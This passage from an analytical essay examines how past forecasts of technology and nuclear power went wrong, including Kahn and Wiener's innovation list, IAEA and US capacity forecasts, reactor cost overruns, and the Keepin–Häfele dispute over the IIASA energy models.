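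Simon and Kahn treated evidence unevenly. They wanted much more proof before accepting that carbon dioxide was dangerous, but they accepted low estimates of nuclear costs when utilities' bills already suggested higher ones. One would expect this if their hopes had influenced them, but it does not prove the influence, because many engineers and officials who did not object to *Global 2000* also believed that reactors would be cheap.

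### Kahn's hundred innovations

Kahn had made a much longer list of forecasts in 1967. In *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener named one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. These included pagers and perhaps pocket phones, but also individual flying platforms and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight reviewers to judge Kahn and Wiener's list, and they rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80 percent, 80 or more of the forecasts should have succeeded, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. The reviewers judged about 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

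Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology. As computing became cheaper and more capable, more people could experiment with it, and their inventions helped sustain the trend. Solar panels later followed a similar path, with prices falling by about 99 percent since 1980. Simon and Kahn had dismissed solar energy as too "dilute" to compete for most purposes. They were still right in 2000, but dismissing it was a surprising mistake for people with so much faith in invention.

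The scores depend on one small panel, and some of the forecasts were vague enough that a generous reviewer could accept what a strict one would reject. Albright also divided the list into nine fields averaging about eleven forecasts each, so two changed verdicts could move a field's score by nearly 20 percentage points. The gap between computing and the other fields is probably too large to be an accident of judging, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed old forecasts, still considered Albright's method reasonable.

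Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reached a similar view without a panel. He wrote that anyone who in 1966 had projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, as Kahn's institute did. Kay thought that such a forecaster would have underestimated progress only in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's result, since Kahn and Wiener could correctly predict that an electronic device would exist without foreseeing how far the technology would advance.

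Kahn's enthusiasm may have made his list too optimistic, but earlier forecasters did little better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and people who predicted that things would stay the same were about as accurate as those who predicted change. The two studies used different lists and different judges, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

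## Official forecasts of nuclear power

American officials had been predicting cheap nuclear power for thirty years when Simon and Kahn predicted it. In the best-known prediction, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in September 1954 that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter." He also expected those children to know of great famines only as history and to live far longer than their parents.

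### What Strauss meant

President Eisenhower had signed a new Atomic Energy Act a few weeks earlier. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) notes that the act created a private nuclear power industry. The industry came to regret Strauss's phrase, and in 1980 its trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that he had meant fusion, which joins light atoms. Nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy atoms. The commission's fusion program was still secret in 1954, so he could not have mentioned it by name.

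Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the claim that he meant fusion, as he reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The speech was about fission. A few days later, when reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors, he said that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. He almost certainly meant fission, and his forecast failed.

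But Strauss told the science writers that a serious governmental body "ought not to indulge in predictions" and that he would offer some as a private person. Power companies disowned the phrase. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, somebody would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what officials expected, and the figures they published are a better guide.

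### Agencies with a product to promote

Congress had given the commission the conflicting jobs of building up a nuclear industry and keeping it safe. The historian Daniel Pope describes in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* how the commission regulated private companies while offering them subsidies to build reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies, with the NRC responsible for regulation.

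David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, said in 1963 that people had advocated nuclear power too strongly because they were determined to prove that the atom had a peaceful use. He was describing advocacy in general, though, and did not say which forecasts it had distorted.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, also has a duty to promote nuclear energy. The front matter of its *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) gives the agency's principal objective as "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity.

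### The size of the errors

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, written by Goodman and Krymm for the IAEA in 1975, collected forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. The forecasts are in gigawatts of electrical capacity (GWe), and one GWe is about the output of one large reactor.

| Year of forecast | US capacity expected in 1980 (GWe) |
|---|---|
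| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1971 | 151 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |
| Actual | about 52 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate, and it was too low. The 1974 forecast for 1980 was nearly double the outcome, even though it looked only six years ahead and utilities had already started most of the reactors that could open by then. Forecasters knew which reactors were coming but badly misjudged how long they would take to build.

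The errors for 2000 were much larger. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 GWe of nuclear capacity by then, and in 1974 it narrowed the range to between 850 and 1,400 GWe. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 98 GWe. Even the low end of the 1974 range exceeded the combined capacity of all American power stations in 2000, about 810 GWe.

Goodman and Krymm's reference case for the world, which they also labeled "most likely", went wrong in the same way:

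| Year | Expected in 1975 (GWe) | Actual (GWe) | Expected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 134 | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 | 247 | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 1,355 | 319 | 4.2 |
| 2000 | 3,600 | 350 | 10.3 |

Goodman and Krymm discussed financing, licensing and public opposition, and calculated that without such constraints nuclear capacity might reach 5,300 GWe in 2000. But they thought the reference case would barely change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third. That case included 856 GWe of breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. In 2000 the world had only a few breeders, with a total capacity of about 1 GWe.

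### Demand or nuclear's share

A forecast of nuclear capacity combines a forecast of the world's total electrical capacity with a forecast of the nuclear share. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear power to make up close to 40 percent of the total in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GWe. The IAEA later gave the actual total as 3,165 GWe, of which 11.1 percent was nuclear.

| | Expected | Actual | Expected ÷ actual |
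|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 9,000 GWe | 3,165 GWe | 2.8 |
| Nuclear share | 40% | 11.1% | 3.6 |
| Nuclear capacity | 3,600 GWe | 350 GWe | 10.3 |

Correcting only the forecast's total generating capacity would have given a nuclear figure of about 1,270 GWe, and correcting only nuclear's share would have given about 1,000 GWe. The two errors multiply, so they are fairly compared by their logarithms. By that measure, the total accounts for 45 percent of the miss and nuclear's share for 55 percent. The forecast left out mainland China, which had about 320 GWe of power stations in 2000. If China is also left out of the actual figures, the two errors are almost equal, at a factor of about 3.2 each.

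This split probably understates the effect of demand. Most existing stations ran on fossil fuels or water power, so nuclear power could gain share only as utilities built new stations, and they built far fewer than expected. To get from actual capacity in 1980 to the forecast for 2000, the world had to add about 7,100 GWe, about 49 percent of it nuclear. The world added only about 1,300 GWe. If 49 percent of that had been nuclear, nuclear capacity in 2000 would have been about 770 GWe, a little over twice the real figure. By this calculation, weak demand made the forecast 4.7 times too high and utilities' choice of other kinds of station made it 2.2 times too high, so demand accounts for about two-thirds of the miss.

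### Why demand was lower than expected

Before the oil crisis, according to Goodman and Krymm, forecasters firmly believed that electricity use would keep growing by 7 or 8 percent a year. World capacity grew by about 2.7 percent a year between 1980 and 2000. Over 25 years, growth of 7 percent multiplies a quantity by 5.4, and growth of 2.7 percent multiplies it by 1.9. That difference alone makes a forecast 2.8 times the actual figure, which matches the error in total capacity.

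In the United States, growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 percent between 1973 and 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a 1984 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. In the early 1970s, most utilities had forecast demand by extending the past trend, without considering prices or national income. The real price of electricity had fallen for twenty years, which encouraged people to use more of it, and the utilities in effect assumed that the price would keep falling. Instead, it rose by about 4 percent a year from 1970 to 1982.

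Some forecasters extended two trends at once. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had run a company that built reactors, noticed that the share of America's energy used to generate electricity was growing by 2.6 percent a year. He projected a share of 50 percent by 2000, but it reached 33 percent. Total energy use was also lower than he expected, so the two errors multiplied in his forecast of electricity use. Craig and colleagues point out that his analysis included no economics.

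Better economics did not solve the problem. Craig and colleagues describe a later test of energy models from about 1980. The models gave the right consumption for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones, and they did not account for technology improving in response to events. Hans Landsberg, who had led the 1963 study by Resources for the Future, looked back on it two decades later and wrote that a forecaster is a "captive of the time of writing".

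Some of the forecasters who overestimated demand had no interest in selling reactors, so enthusiasm for nuclear power is a poor explanation for most of the overestimate. It may explain some of it, since in 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission cited rapid growth in demand as an argument for nuclear power.

These mistakes were expensive. Pope describes a 1968 plan for the Pacific Northwest that called for 20 large power stations by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started building five and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the cost first estimated. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

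### What reactors were supposed to cost

Cost is the most obvious reason nuclear power's share was so much smaller than expected. In *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, Gielecki and Hewlett reproduce a 1986 analysis by the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office. The analysis compares utilities' estimates of the cost of 75 nuclear plants, made at various stages, with the actual costs, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

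| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Estimate at 90% complete | Actual cost | Actual ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $583 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $877 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,105 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,773 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,160 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $1,937 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

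Utilities learned from experience, but too slowly. Their first estimates rose with every group of plants, yet they expected the plants begun in 1976 and 1977 to cost $794 per kilowatt, when those begun in 1968 and 1969, many just completed, had cost $1,062. Even when a plant was 90 percent complete, its final cost averaged about 14 percent more than the utility expected.

### Why the estimates were wrong

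Neither high interest rates nor general inflation can explain the overruns in the table. The figures are in constant dollars, and they are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as though the utility had built the plant in a single night. Interest did make the final bills larger, and it put nuclear power at a disadvantage because construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity and reactors took longer to build than coal plants.

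The nuclear industry blamed regulation, and there is good evidence that regulation raised costs. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a typical plant begun in 1967 needed 3.5 hours of manual labor per kilowatt, while plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985 needed 21.6. Builders replaced simple pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with earthquake shock absorbers costing many thousands. Steel supports for nuclear plants cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to more rules.

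But the plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice their first estimates, and utilities had finished most of them before either accident. Three Mile Island did not cause the collapse in orders either, since American utilities placed their last order of the century in 1978, the year before it. The expected costs of plants under construction in 1983 ranged from $840 per kilowatt for Duke Power's McGuire station to about $3,500 for Shoreham on Long Island, although the same federal agency regulated both. Utilities that had built reactors before tended to build them more cheaply. Pope reports that most studies found the costs of regulation largely justified by safety. Even if that is right, anyone forecasting the cost of a reactor should have included them.

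Design decisions also contributed. Manufacturers moved to very large reactors before they had much experience with small ones, because they expected larger plants to cost less per kilowatt. Gielecki and Hewlett report that, for a given construction time, larger plants did cost less per kilowatt, but they took so much longer to build that the saving disappeared. Most American reactors were one-off designs, and builders often started work before engineers had finished the drawings.

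Weak demand explains cancellations better than it explains overruns. American utilities canceled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they canceled, although the same slump in demand affected both kinds of plant. Cost probably explains the difference. The real cost of a new nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between 1971 and the 1980s, while that of a coal plant roughly tripled.

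Promotion had its clearest effect in the mid-1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete "turnkey" plants at fixed prices. The companies expected to lose money on these plants but hoped to attract later customers. Utilities ordered 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. A buyer who took the turnkey price as evidence of what a reactor cost would have underestimated the cost even without being biased.

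This cannot explain all the overruns, which continued for another decade, when utilities were paying the bills themselves and had their own experience to guide them. Utilities could usually recover their costs from customers, so they had less to lose from a low estimate than most companies would. Gielecki and Hewlett add that builders of large engineering projects often underestimate costs, especially when the technology is new. So some of the error would probably have occurred even if nobody had been promoting nuclear power.

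### Forecasts that were too low

If the IAEA's forecasts were too high only because it wanted nuclear power to expand, they should have stayed too high for as long as it wanted this, but its later record is more mixed. Since the 1980s the agency has published a low and a high estimate, which it describes as a range that experts consider plausible rather than as forecasts. An outcome outside that range is still evidence against the estimates.

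| Made in | For the year | Low (GWe) | High (GWe) | Actual (GWe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2000 | 502 | 702 | 350 |
| 1990 | 2005 | 450 | 528 | 368 |
| 2000 | 2005 | 363 | 378 | 368 |
| 2000 | 2020 | 300 | 520 | 393 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 416 | 516 | 393 |

Kim's *IAEA Raises 2050 Nuclear Power Generation Forecast* gives the actual figure for 2020. The low estimate from 2000 was that nuclear capacity would shrink by 50 GWe over twenty years, but capacity grew by 43 GWe.

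The agency's mission was the same in 2000 as in 1985, so it cannot explain why the agency's estimates fell so far. Events shortly before each estimate explain the fall better. World nuclear capacity nearly doubled between 1980 and 1985, and the experts expected rapid growth to continue. Capacity grew by only about 10 percent in the 1990s, and their low estimate then projected a decline. By 2005 several Asian countries had announced new plans, and the estimates rose again. Analysts who gave too much weight to the few years before each estimate would have produced much the same series of estimates, whatever they hoped for.

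Even so, the forecasts tended to be too high. In three of the five rows, the outcome was below the low estimate, and it never exceeded the high one. One likely reason is that the IAEA bases its estimates on the plans of governments and utilities, and its high estimate assumes that they will carry out these plans almost completely. The projections therefore incorporate national targets, which countries miss more often than they exceed. The IAEA's wish to see nuclear power grow may also have contributed, but the two effects cannot be separated using the table.

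Other forecasters became too cautious after years of disappointment. In 1994 the Energy Information Administration projected that American electricity demand would grow by about 1.1 percent a year through 2010, or 1.5 percent if the economy did better than expected. The actual rate was about 1.5 percent. Goodman and Krymm had also underestimated how well reactors would run. They assumed a reactor would produce 70 percent of its maximum output over a year, but by 2005 the world average was 81 percent.

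### The latest projections for 2050

The IAEA has raised its projections six years in a row. In September 2020 it projected 363 to 715 GWe of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2050, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA* (2020). The range is now 641 to 1,045 GWe, as Hunt (2026) reports in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. The low estimate has risen by 77 percent in six years, but actual capacity was 377 GWe at the end of 2025, slightly less than in 2020, partly because the agency no longer counts some idle Japanese reactors.

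The agency attributes the change partly to disruptions to oil and gas supplies since 2022 and new interest from lenders such as the World Bank. Its head, Rafael Grossi, also cited demand from data centers for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026). The International Energy Agency, a separate body, raised its own nuclear forecast in November, as World Nuclear News reported in *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). Grossi somewhat overstated nuclear power's present role when he told the UN General Assembly that it supplied 10 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. His agency's report puts the figure at 8.4 percent, down from 8.7 percent the year before.

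To reach even the low estimate, the world would have to add about 11 GWe a year, after allowing for closures. Between 2000 and 2025 it added about 1 GWe a year. The high estimate requires about 27 GWe a year, more than the roughly 23 GWe a year added in the early 1980s, the fastest five years between 1980 and 2005. The IAEA describes its low case as a continuation of current trends, but it must mean trends in plans and policies, because reactor completions show no such trend.

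The industry's own figure, from the World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals*, is higher still, at 1,467 GWe by 2050. It includes every planned or proposed reactor, plus any further capacity countries would need to meet their national targets. The figure is therefore a target, although the association calls it a projection.

In 2005 the IAEA projected that the world would have between 418 and 640 GWe of nuclear capacity in 2030. The low estimate is still possible, since more than 60 reactors are under construction. To reach the high estimate, the world would have to add more than 260 GWe in five years, over twice what it added in the early 1980s.

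## The IIASA energy study and the dispute over its assumptions

Most official forecasters of nuclear power extended past trends or added up utilities' plans. A team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, tried instead to work out from costs and resources how much nuclear power the world would need. Scientific institutions from 17 countries on both sides of the Cold War supported the institute. After more than seven years of work, the team published its results in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*, which concluded that nuclear power would have to expand enormously.

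Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study the team's computer models and soon began to doubt them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) estimated that the study had taken more than 225 person-years and a research budget of about $6.5 million. Over 140 scientists took part, though many had no role in the scenarios he criticized. Their leader was Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had earlier directed West Germany's work on breeder reactors.

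### Two scenarios for 2030

As Häfele explained in *Need for Nuclear Power Worldwide*, the team divided the world into seven regions and wrote a high and a low scenario for each. World population reached 8 billion by 2030 in both, but the economy grew faster in the high one. The table gives the world's rate of energy use in terawatts (a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts), counting all the heat from fuel, not just the electricity.

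| | 1975 | 2030, low | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Gas | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Coal | 2.3 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Nuclear | 0.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Solar | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total, with hydropower and other sources | 8.2 | 22.4 | 35.7 |

Nuclear power supplied about 23 percent of total energy in each scenario, and breeder reactors produced at least 60 percent of that. Keepin calculated that the world would have to finish a large reactor every four to six days for fifty years, or about 60 to 90 a year, far more than it completed even in the early 1980s.

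The team used three main computer models. MEDEE-2 estimated energy demand from assumptions about population, income and ways of life. MESSAGE then calculated the cheapest way to meet that demand, and IMPACT estimated how much capital, labor and material the new mines and power stations would need. In the team's published diagram, these results fed back to the start, and the cycle repeated until all the figures agreed.

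Häfele called the scenarios "indicators" and not predictions, but he also drew what he called robust conclusions from them. Schrattenholzer, a former member of the team, wrote in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993) that its members had thought there was a 50 percent chance that real demand would fall between the two scenarios. Because the team attached a probability to this range, it is fair to score it as a forecast.

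### How a cost-minimizing model chooses

MESSAGE used linear programming, which finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of conditions. "Linear" means that costs and conditions change in proportion to the amounts in the plan, so the thousandth power station costs as much as the first.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity. Technology A costs 1.00 per unit and technology B costs 1.02. If the region takes *a* units from A and *b* units from B, the problem is to minimize

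1.00*a* + 1.02*b*

on the condition that *a* + *b* = 100 and neither is negative. Every unit from B adds 0.02 to the bill, so the model builds only A. It turns to B only when A reaches some limit, such as a maximum of 60 units.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Limit on A | Units from A | Units from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.02 | None | 100 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.05 | 1.02 | None | 0 | 100 |

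In the last row, a 5 percent rise in the cost of A moves all production to B, although an equal split would cost only about 1.5 percent more than the cheapest plan. *Global sensitivity analysis to enhance the transparency and rigour of energy system optimisation modelling* calls this "penny-switching". Real utilities would probably build some of each, because costs vary from place to place and nobody knows them exactly in advance.

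Modelers prevent the most extreme switches by limiting how fast each technology can grow, but those limits then determine much of the result. In the second row, the modeler entered the 60, and the 40 is the remaining demand.

### Keepin's tests

Keepin tried to reproduce the IIASA scenarios with a hand calculator. He took the team's demand estimates as given, ranked the energy sources by their assumed costs, and used each one up to its limit before the next. For the region that included Western Europe and Japan, his results matched the published supplies of coal, oil and gas almost exactly. The team had capped the region's coal mining at 550 gigawatts in 1980, rising to 1,000 by 2015, and the amounts mined in MESSAGE's results were exactly equal to those caps.

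His electricity results matched the high scenario until 2010 and differed only a little after that. For most technologies, the team had set the limit on new power stations with a formula:

yearly additions = growth factor × yearly additions in the previous period + starting amount

For example, with a growth factor of 1.5 and a starting amount of 10, the additions would be 10, 25, 47.5 and so on. Once breeders became cheaper than the alternatives, MESSAGE added them as fast as the formula allowed. The graph therefore showed breeders taking over the electricity supply mainly because of the growth factor, starting amount and starting date that the team had chosen.

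The breeders' cost advantage was tiny. In this region, electricity from conventional light water reactors cost $136 per kilowatt-year until 2005. The region then used up the uranium that the team had classed as cheap, and the cost jumped to $146. Breeders cost $143, which made them 2 percent cheaper, so MESSAGE switched to them. The team had classed only 1.6 percent of Latin America's uranium as cheap. Keepin calculated that if they had classed 8.7 percent as cheap, the low scenario there would have contained no breeders.

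The low scenario for South Asia and much of Africa was odder still, because MESSAGE added breeders there even though light water reactors were cheaper. Keepin found that the team's computer files contained undocumented reductions in the cost of coal power. These reductions seem to have limited the early construction of light water reactors in the model, which left a gap for breeders to fill later.

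The team had published some sensitivity tests but had avoided the most important question, which was how much the results depended on the relative costs of energy sources. In one test they doubled the cost of every source of electricity, and demand fell by only 8 percent. This could not change which source was cheapest. If source A costs 1.00 and source B costs 1.02, the model builds only A, and it still does so when both costs double. In 1975 researchers at the institute had varied the costs of individual technologies in an earlier version of the model. They found that a technology's share of the energy supply could range from zero to more than 70 percent, but the team did not cite this work in its later reports.

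Keepin therefore changed the relative costs in the low scenario for the United States and Canada, in which nuclear power supplied 77 percent of electricity in 2030 and coal 8 percent. When he raised nuclear costs by 16 percent and the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7 percent, nuclear power disappeared and coal rose to 85 percent. The costs of real reactors were already rising by much more than 16 percent.

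### The rebuttal

Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. A physicist can use a model to predict, and an economist can use one to extend short-term trends, but they said they had used theirs to keep a large set of assumptions consistent across seven regions and fifty years. They said they had always known that linear programming solutions "flip-flop" when costs change slightly, and that an answer looks obvious once someone has found it.

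This is a good defense of using a simple model. If several regions plan to import the same oil, a consistency check will catch the mistake. Häfele and Rogner gave another example from the region that included Western Europe and Japan. Keepin had suggested that coal would replace nuclear power there if nuclear costs rose, but the region was already mining and importing all the coal that the limits allowed. However, a model that only checks consistency cannot show that its assumptions are right, because two opposite energy plans can both be consistent.

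They also objected to Keepin's description of the inputs as arbitrary. The team had studied resources and constraints before anyone ran the models. To set the coal limits, for example, they had asked experts how much Europe could mine, how much other regions would export, and how much the harbors could handle. In their view, Keepin could do his calculations in an afternoon only because other people had spent years preparing the numbers. "Arbitrary" was probably too strong a word, but the team had itself called some of its figures "guesstimates" and had published little of its reasoning, so outsiders could not tell the careful estimates from the guesses.

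Häfele and Rogner said that they had never claimed to have formally closed the cycle between the models. They had adjusted many of the figures by judgment, which they considered a virtue. They said they had not fed IMPACT's results back into the forecasts of economic growth because the energy industry was too small a part of the economy for the effect to show. The book admits that this link was missing, but the team wrote in other publications that the models ran in a full cycle.

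Their strongest evidence came from running Keepin's test on MESSAGE itself. They raised nuclear costs by 16 percent and the coal limit by 7 percent, and nuclear power survived:

| Electricity in the US and Canada, 2030 (gigawatts, average output) | Original low scenario | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 52 | 382 |
| Light water reactors | 190 | 123 |
| Breeders | 301 | 37 |
| All nuclear | 491 | 160 |

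They then found why Keepin's result was different. His 7 percent compared the total coal mined over fifty years with the total the limits allowed. In 2030 alone, his version needed 2,788 gigawatts of coal and the limit was 2,000, so he had raised that year's limit by almost 40 percent. When they allowed that much coal in MESSAGE, 17 gigawatts of nuclear power still remained. They protested that North America would then depend on coal for 84 percent of its energy, though the figure in their own table is about 65 percent.

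Häfele and Rogner were right about the coal limit. Keepin had called his changes minor, but a 40 percent increase is not minor. He was also wrong that nuclear power would vanish. But Häfele and Rogner's own rerun supports his main criticism. They did not dispute that the smaller increase in coal was modest, and with it nuclear output fell by two-thirds and breeder output by 88 percent. If a 16 percent error in cost can change the results this much, conclusions about the need for breeders are not robust.

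On the 2 percent advantage, they answered that the costs crossed where they did because light water reactors could not run on the world's uranium much beyond 2020 or 2030. Breeders would then have to take over, they said, and the team didn't want results that would make no sense after 2030. This comes close to conceding the point, because the case for breeders came from a judgment about uranium that the team had made before running the model. That judgment assumed a huge nuclear expansion. Häfele had estimated that light water reactors would use up 20 million tons of uranium by about 2020 if nuclear capacity was on its way to 10,000 GWe. Capacity has stayed far below that, and the shortage has not come.

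Häfele and Rogner ended by saying they thought the argument was really about the choice between "soft" energy paths like Lovins's and "hard" ones with large power stations. They refused to tell people who lived on 0.2 kilowatts each that they could hope for no more than 0.6, when North Americans used 10. This was a humane reason to plan for more energy, though not specifically for nuclear energy. Even in their low scenario, people in the poorest regions and Latin America would average 1.1 kilowatts in 2030, compared with 8.2 in the richest.

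### What the institute said about its models

Brian Wynne, who studied the role of science in politics, was working at the institute when Keepin began to circulate his findings. Wynne (1983), in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, recalls that colleagues treated Keepin like a bright student who had discovered what everyone in the field already knew. Wynne checked this against the team's publications and found that the team had presented the models as an important part of the analysis, and that other experts were surprised by how little the models contributed to it.

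Wynne argued that the team was claiming two kinds of authority at once. Scientists can ask the public to trust a calculation because anyone qualified can check it, or to trust their skilled judgment because they have a good record. He said the team presented its results as objective calculation, but defended them as skilled judgment when Keepin checked the calculation. Wynne accepted that all policy analysis needs judgment, but he wanted analysts to say which parts of their work depended on it.

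He illustrated the problem with the word "iteration". In a true iteration, a fixed rule corrects the first guess repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The IIASA team had mostly looked at a result, changed the inputs and run the model again until they were satisfied. Both procedures end with consistent numbers, but in the second the modelers stop when the results match their expectations.

Wynne thought the team's biases were "deeper and indeed of a more subtle kind than recognized", and no less legitimate than anyone else's. He did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. The team had argued that having so many scientists from so many professions made it "impossible for us to hold an extreme one-sided view". A large group protects against one person's quirks, but less so against beliefs that most of its members share.

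The dispute is still used as a warning to modelers, though not always accurately. In *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* (Risk Analysis, 2024), Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues use the IIASA study as an example of how models can close off alternatives by making some policies look too certain. In a 2021 draft, *Unpacking uncertainty in the modelling process for energy policy making*, their account of the case repeats Keepin's figures of 16 and 7 percent but doesn't mention the rebuttal. They also say that nuclear power's share would rise to 77 percent by 2030, but that figure applied only to electricity in North America. Their general concern is still reasonable. They cite a 2018 review which found that only about 5 percent of studies using this kind of energy model had assessed even the uncertainties that can be expressed in numbers.

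### How the scenarios turned out

Schrattenholzer compared the scenarios with what had happened by 1990 and with newer projections. The high scenario was already far too high. The low one was close to actual energy use and has stayed close since. It projected that the world would use the equivalent of 13.4 billion tons of oil in 2020. Actual use was about 13.3 billion tons that year, when the pandemic reduced demand, and about 13.9 billion in 2019. The low scenario was one of the best long-range energy forecasts of its time, although the team had thought demand was as likely as not to be well above it.

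A rival projection did much worse on this measure. The physicist José Goldemberg and his colleagues, critics of the IIASA study, had described a world using only 7.9 billion tons in 2020, but actual use had passed that level by 1990. Schrattenholzer noted that they had described a desirable future rather than the most likely one, so the error should count little against them.

Nuclear power was the low scenario's "biggest miss". The scenario's nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the middle of the range forecasters expected in 1992. The IAEA's forecasters in 1975 could attribute much of their error to weak demand for electricity, but the low scenario's nuclear figure was far too high even though its total was about right.

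Schrattenholzer thought the team had extended the trends of the 1970s too readily. The team had also ignored a warning from colleagues at their own institute, who had studied how new fuels had replaced old ones since the nineteenth century. Their results suggested that nuclear power was growing faster than any earlier fuel had. By 1983 the institute had a new scenario with much less nuclear power. Rogner presented it in April 1984, four months before he and Häfele published their rebuttal.

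### Preference or overconfidence

Some of the nuclear error came from ordinary optimism about costs. The team assumed that a light water reactor would cost $700 per kilowatt in 1975 dollars, or about $1,200 in 1982 dollars. American utilities that started reactors in 1974 and 1975 had expected to pay about half the team's figure and ended up paying nearly twice that figure. Häfele's team therefore seems to have been less optimistic than the companies buying the reactors, though the figures may not treat interest in the same way.

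The team also did not always favor nuclear power. Coal was the largest source of energy in both scenarios for 2030. Solar power was too expensive to appear in MESSAGE's results, so the team added some by hand.

The study's treatment of breeders gives the most reason to suspect a preference for nuclear power. Häfele had spent years developing them, and the model favored them by $3, with undocumented inputs that helped them in at least one region. This does not prove that his values distorted the results, since he may have worked on breeders because he believed that uranium would run short. A team that expected the same shortage and had no attachment to breeders might have set up the model in much the same way, but it would have had less reason to leave the tests of relative costs out of its reports.

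Overconfidence in the model itself is a less convincing explanation, because Häfele and Rogner wrote that they had known about its flip-flops all along. That gave them little reason to rely on it to decide how many breeders to build. They were confident instead in the judgments they had put into it, and when they called the results robust, readers mistook those judgments for the output of a computer.

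## What opponents of nuclear power predicted

The "soft" energy path that Häfele and Rogner saw behind Keepin's criticism came from *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), an article in *Foreign Affairs* that described two ways the United States could supply itself with energy over the next fifty years. Lovins was then 28 and represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain.

The hard path continued the policies of the day. Lovins combined projections from government agencies, Exxon and the power industry, which implied 450 to 800 reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by 2000. On the soft path, Americans would use energy far more efficiently and get a growing share of it from sun, wind and plant matter, relying on coal during the transition.

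Lovins began with what people wanted energy for. Americans used 58 percent of their energy as heat and only about 8 percent for tasks that needed electricity, such as lighting and electronics. He compared warming a house with nuclear electricity to "cutting butter with a chainsaw", because a power station loses about two-thirds of its fuel's energy as waste heat.

### The values behind the soft path

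Lovins wrote that nuclear power would be unattractive even if it were clean, safe and cheap. He argued that large grids put people's lives in the hands of a remote technical elite, and that guarding plutonium would take away some of their civil liberties. He hoped for a society that valued thrift, craftsmanship and neighborliness. In a 1987 passage quoted in *‘Lure of the Renewables’ (Vaclav Smil in 1987 for today)* (Bradley, 2016), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil complained that the goal of soft energy was "a social transformation rather than simply a provision of energy". Lovins had been open about this. His objections did not depend on any forecast, but they gave him a reason to want the soft path to be feasible.

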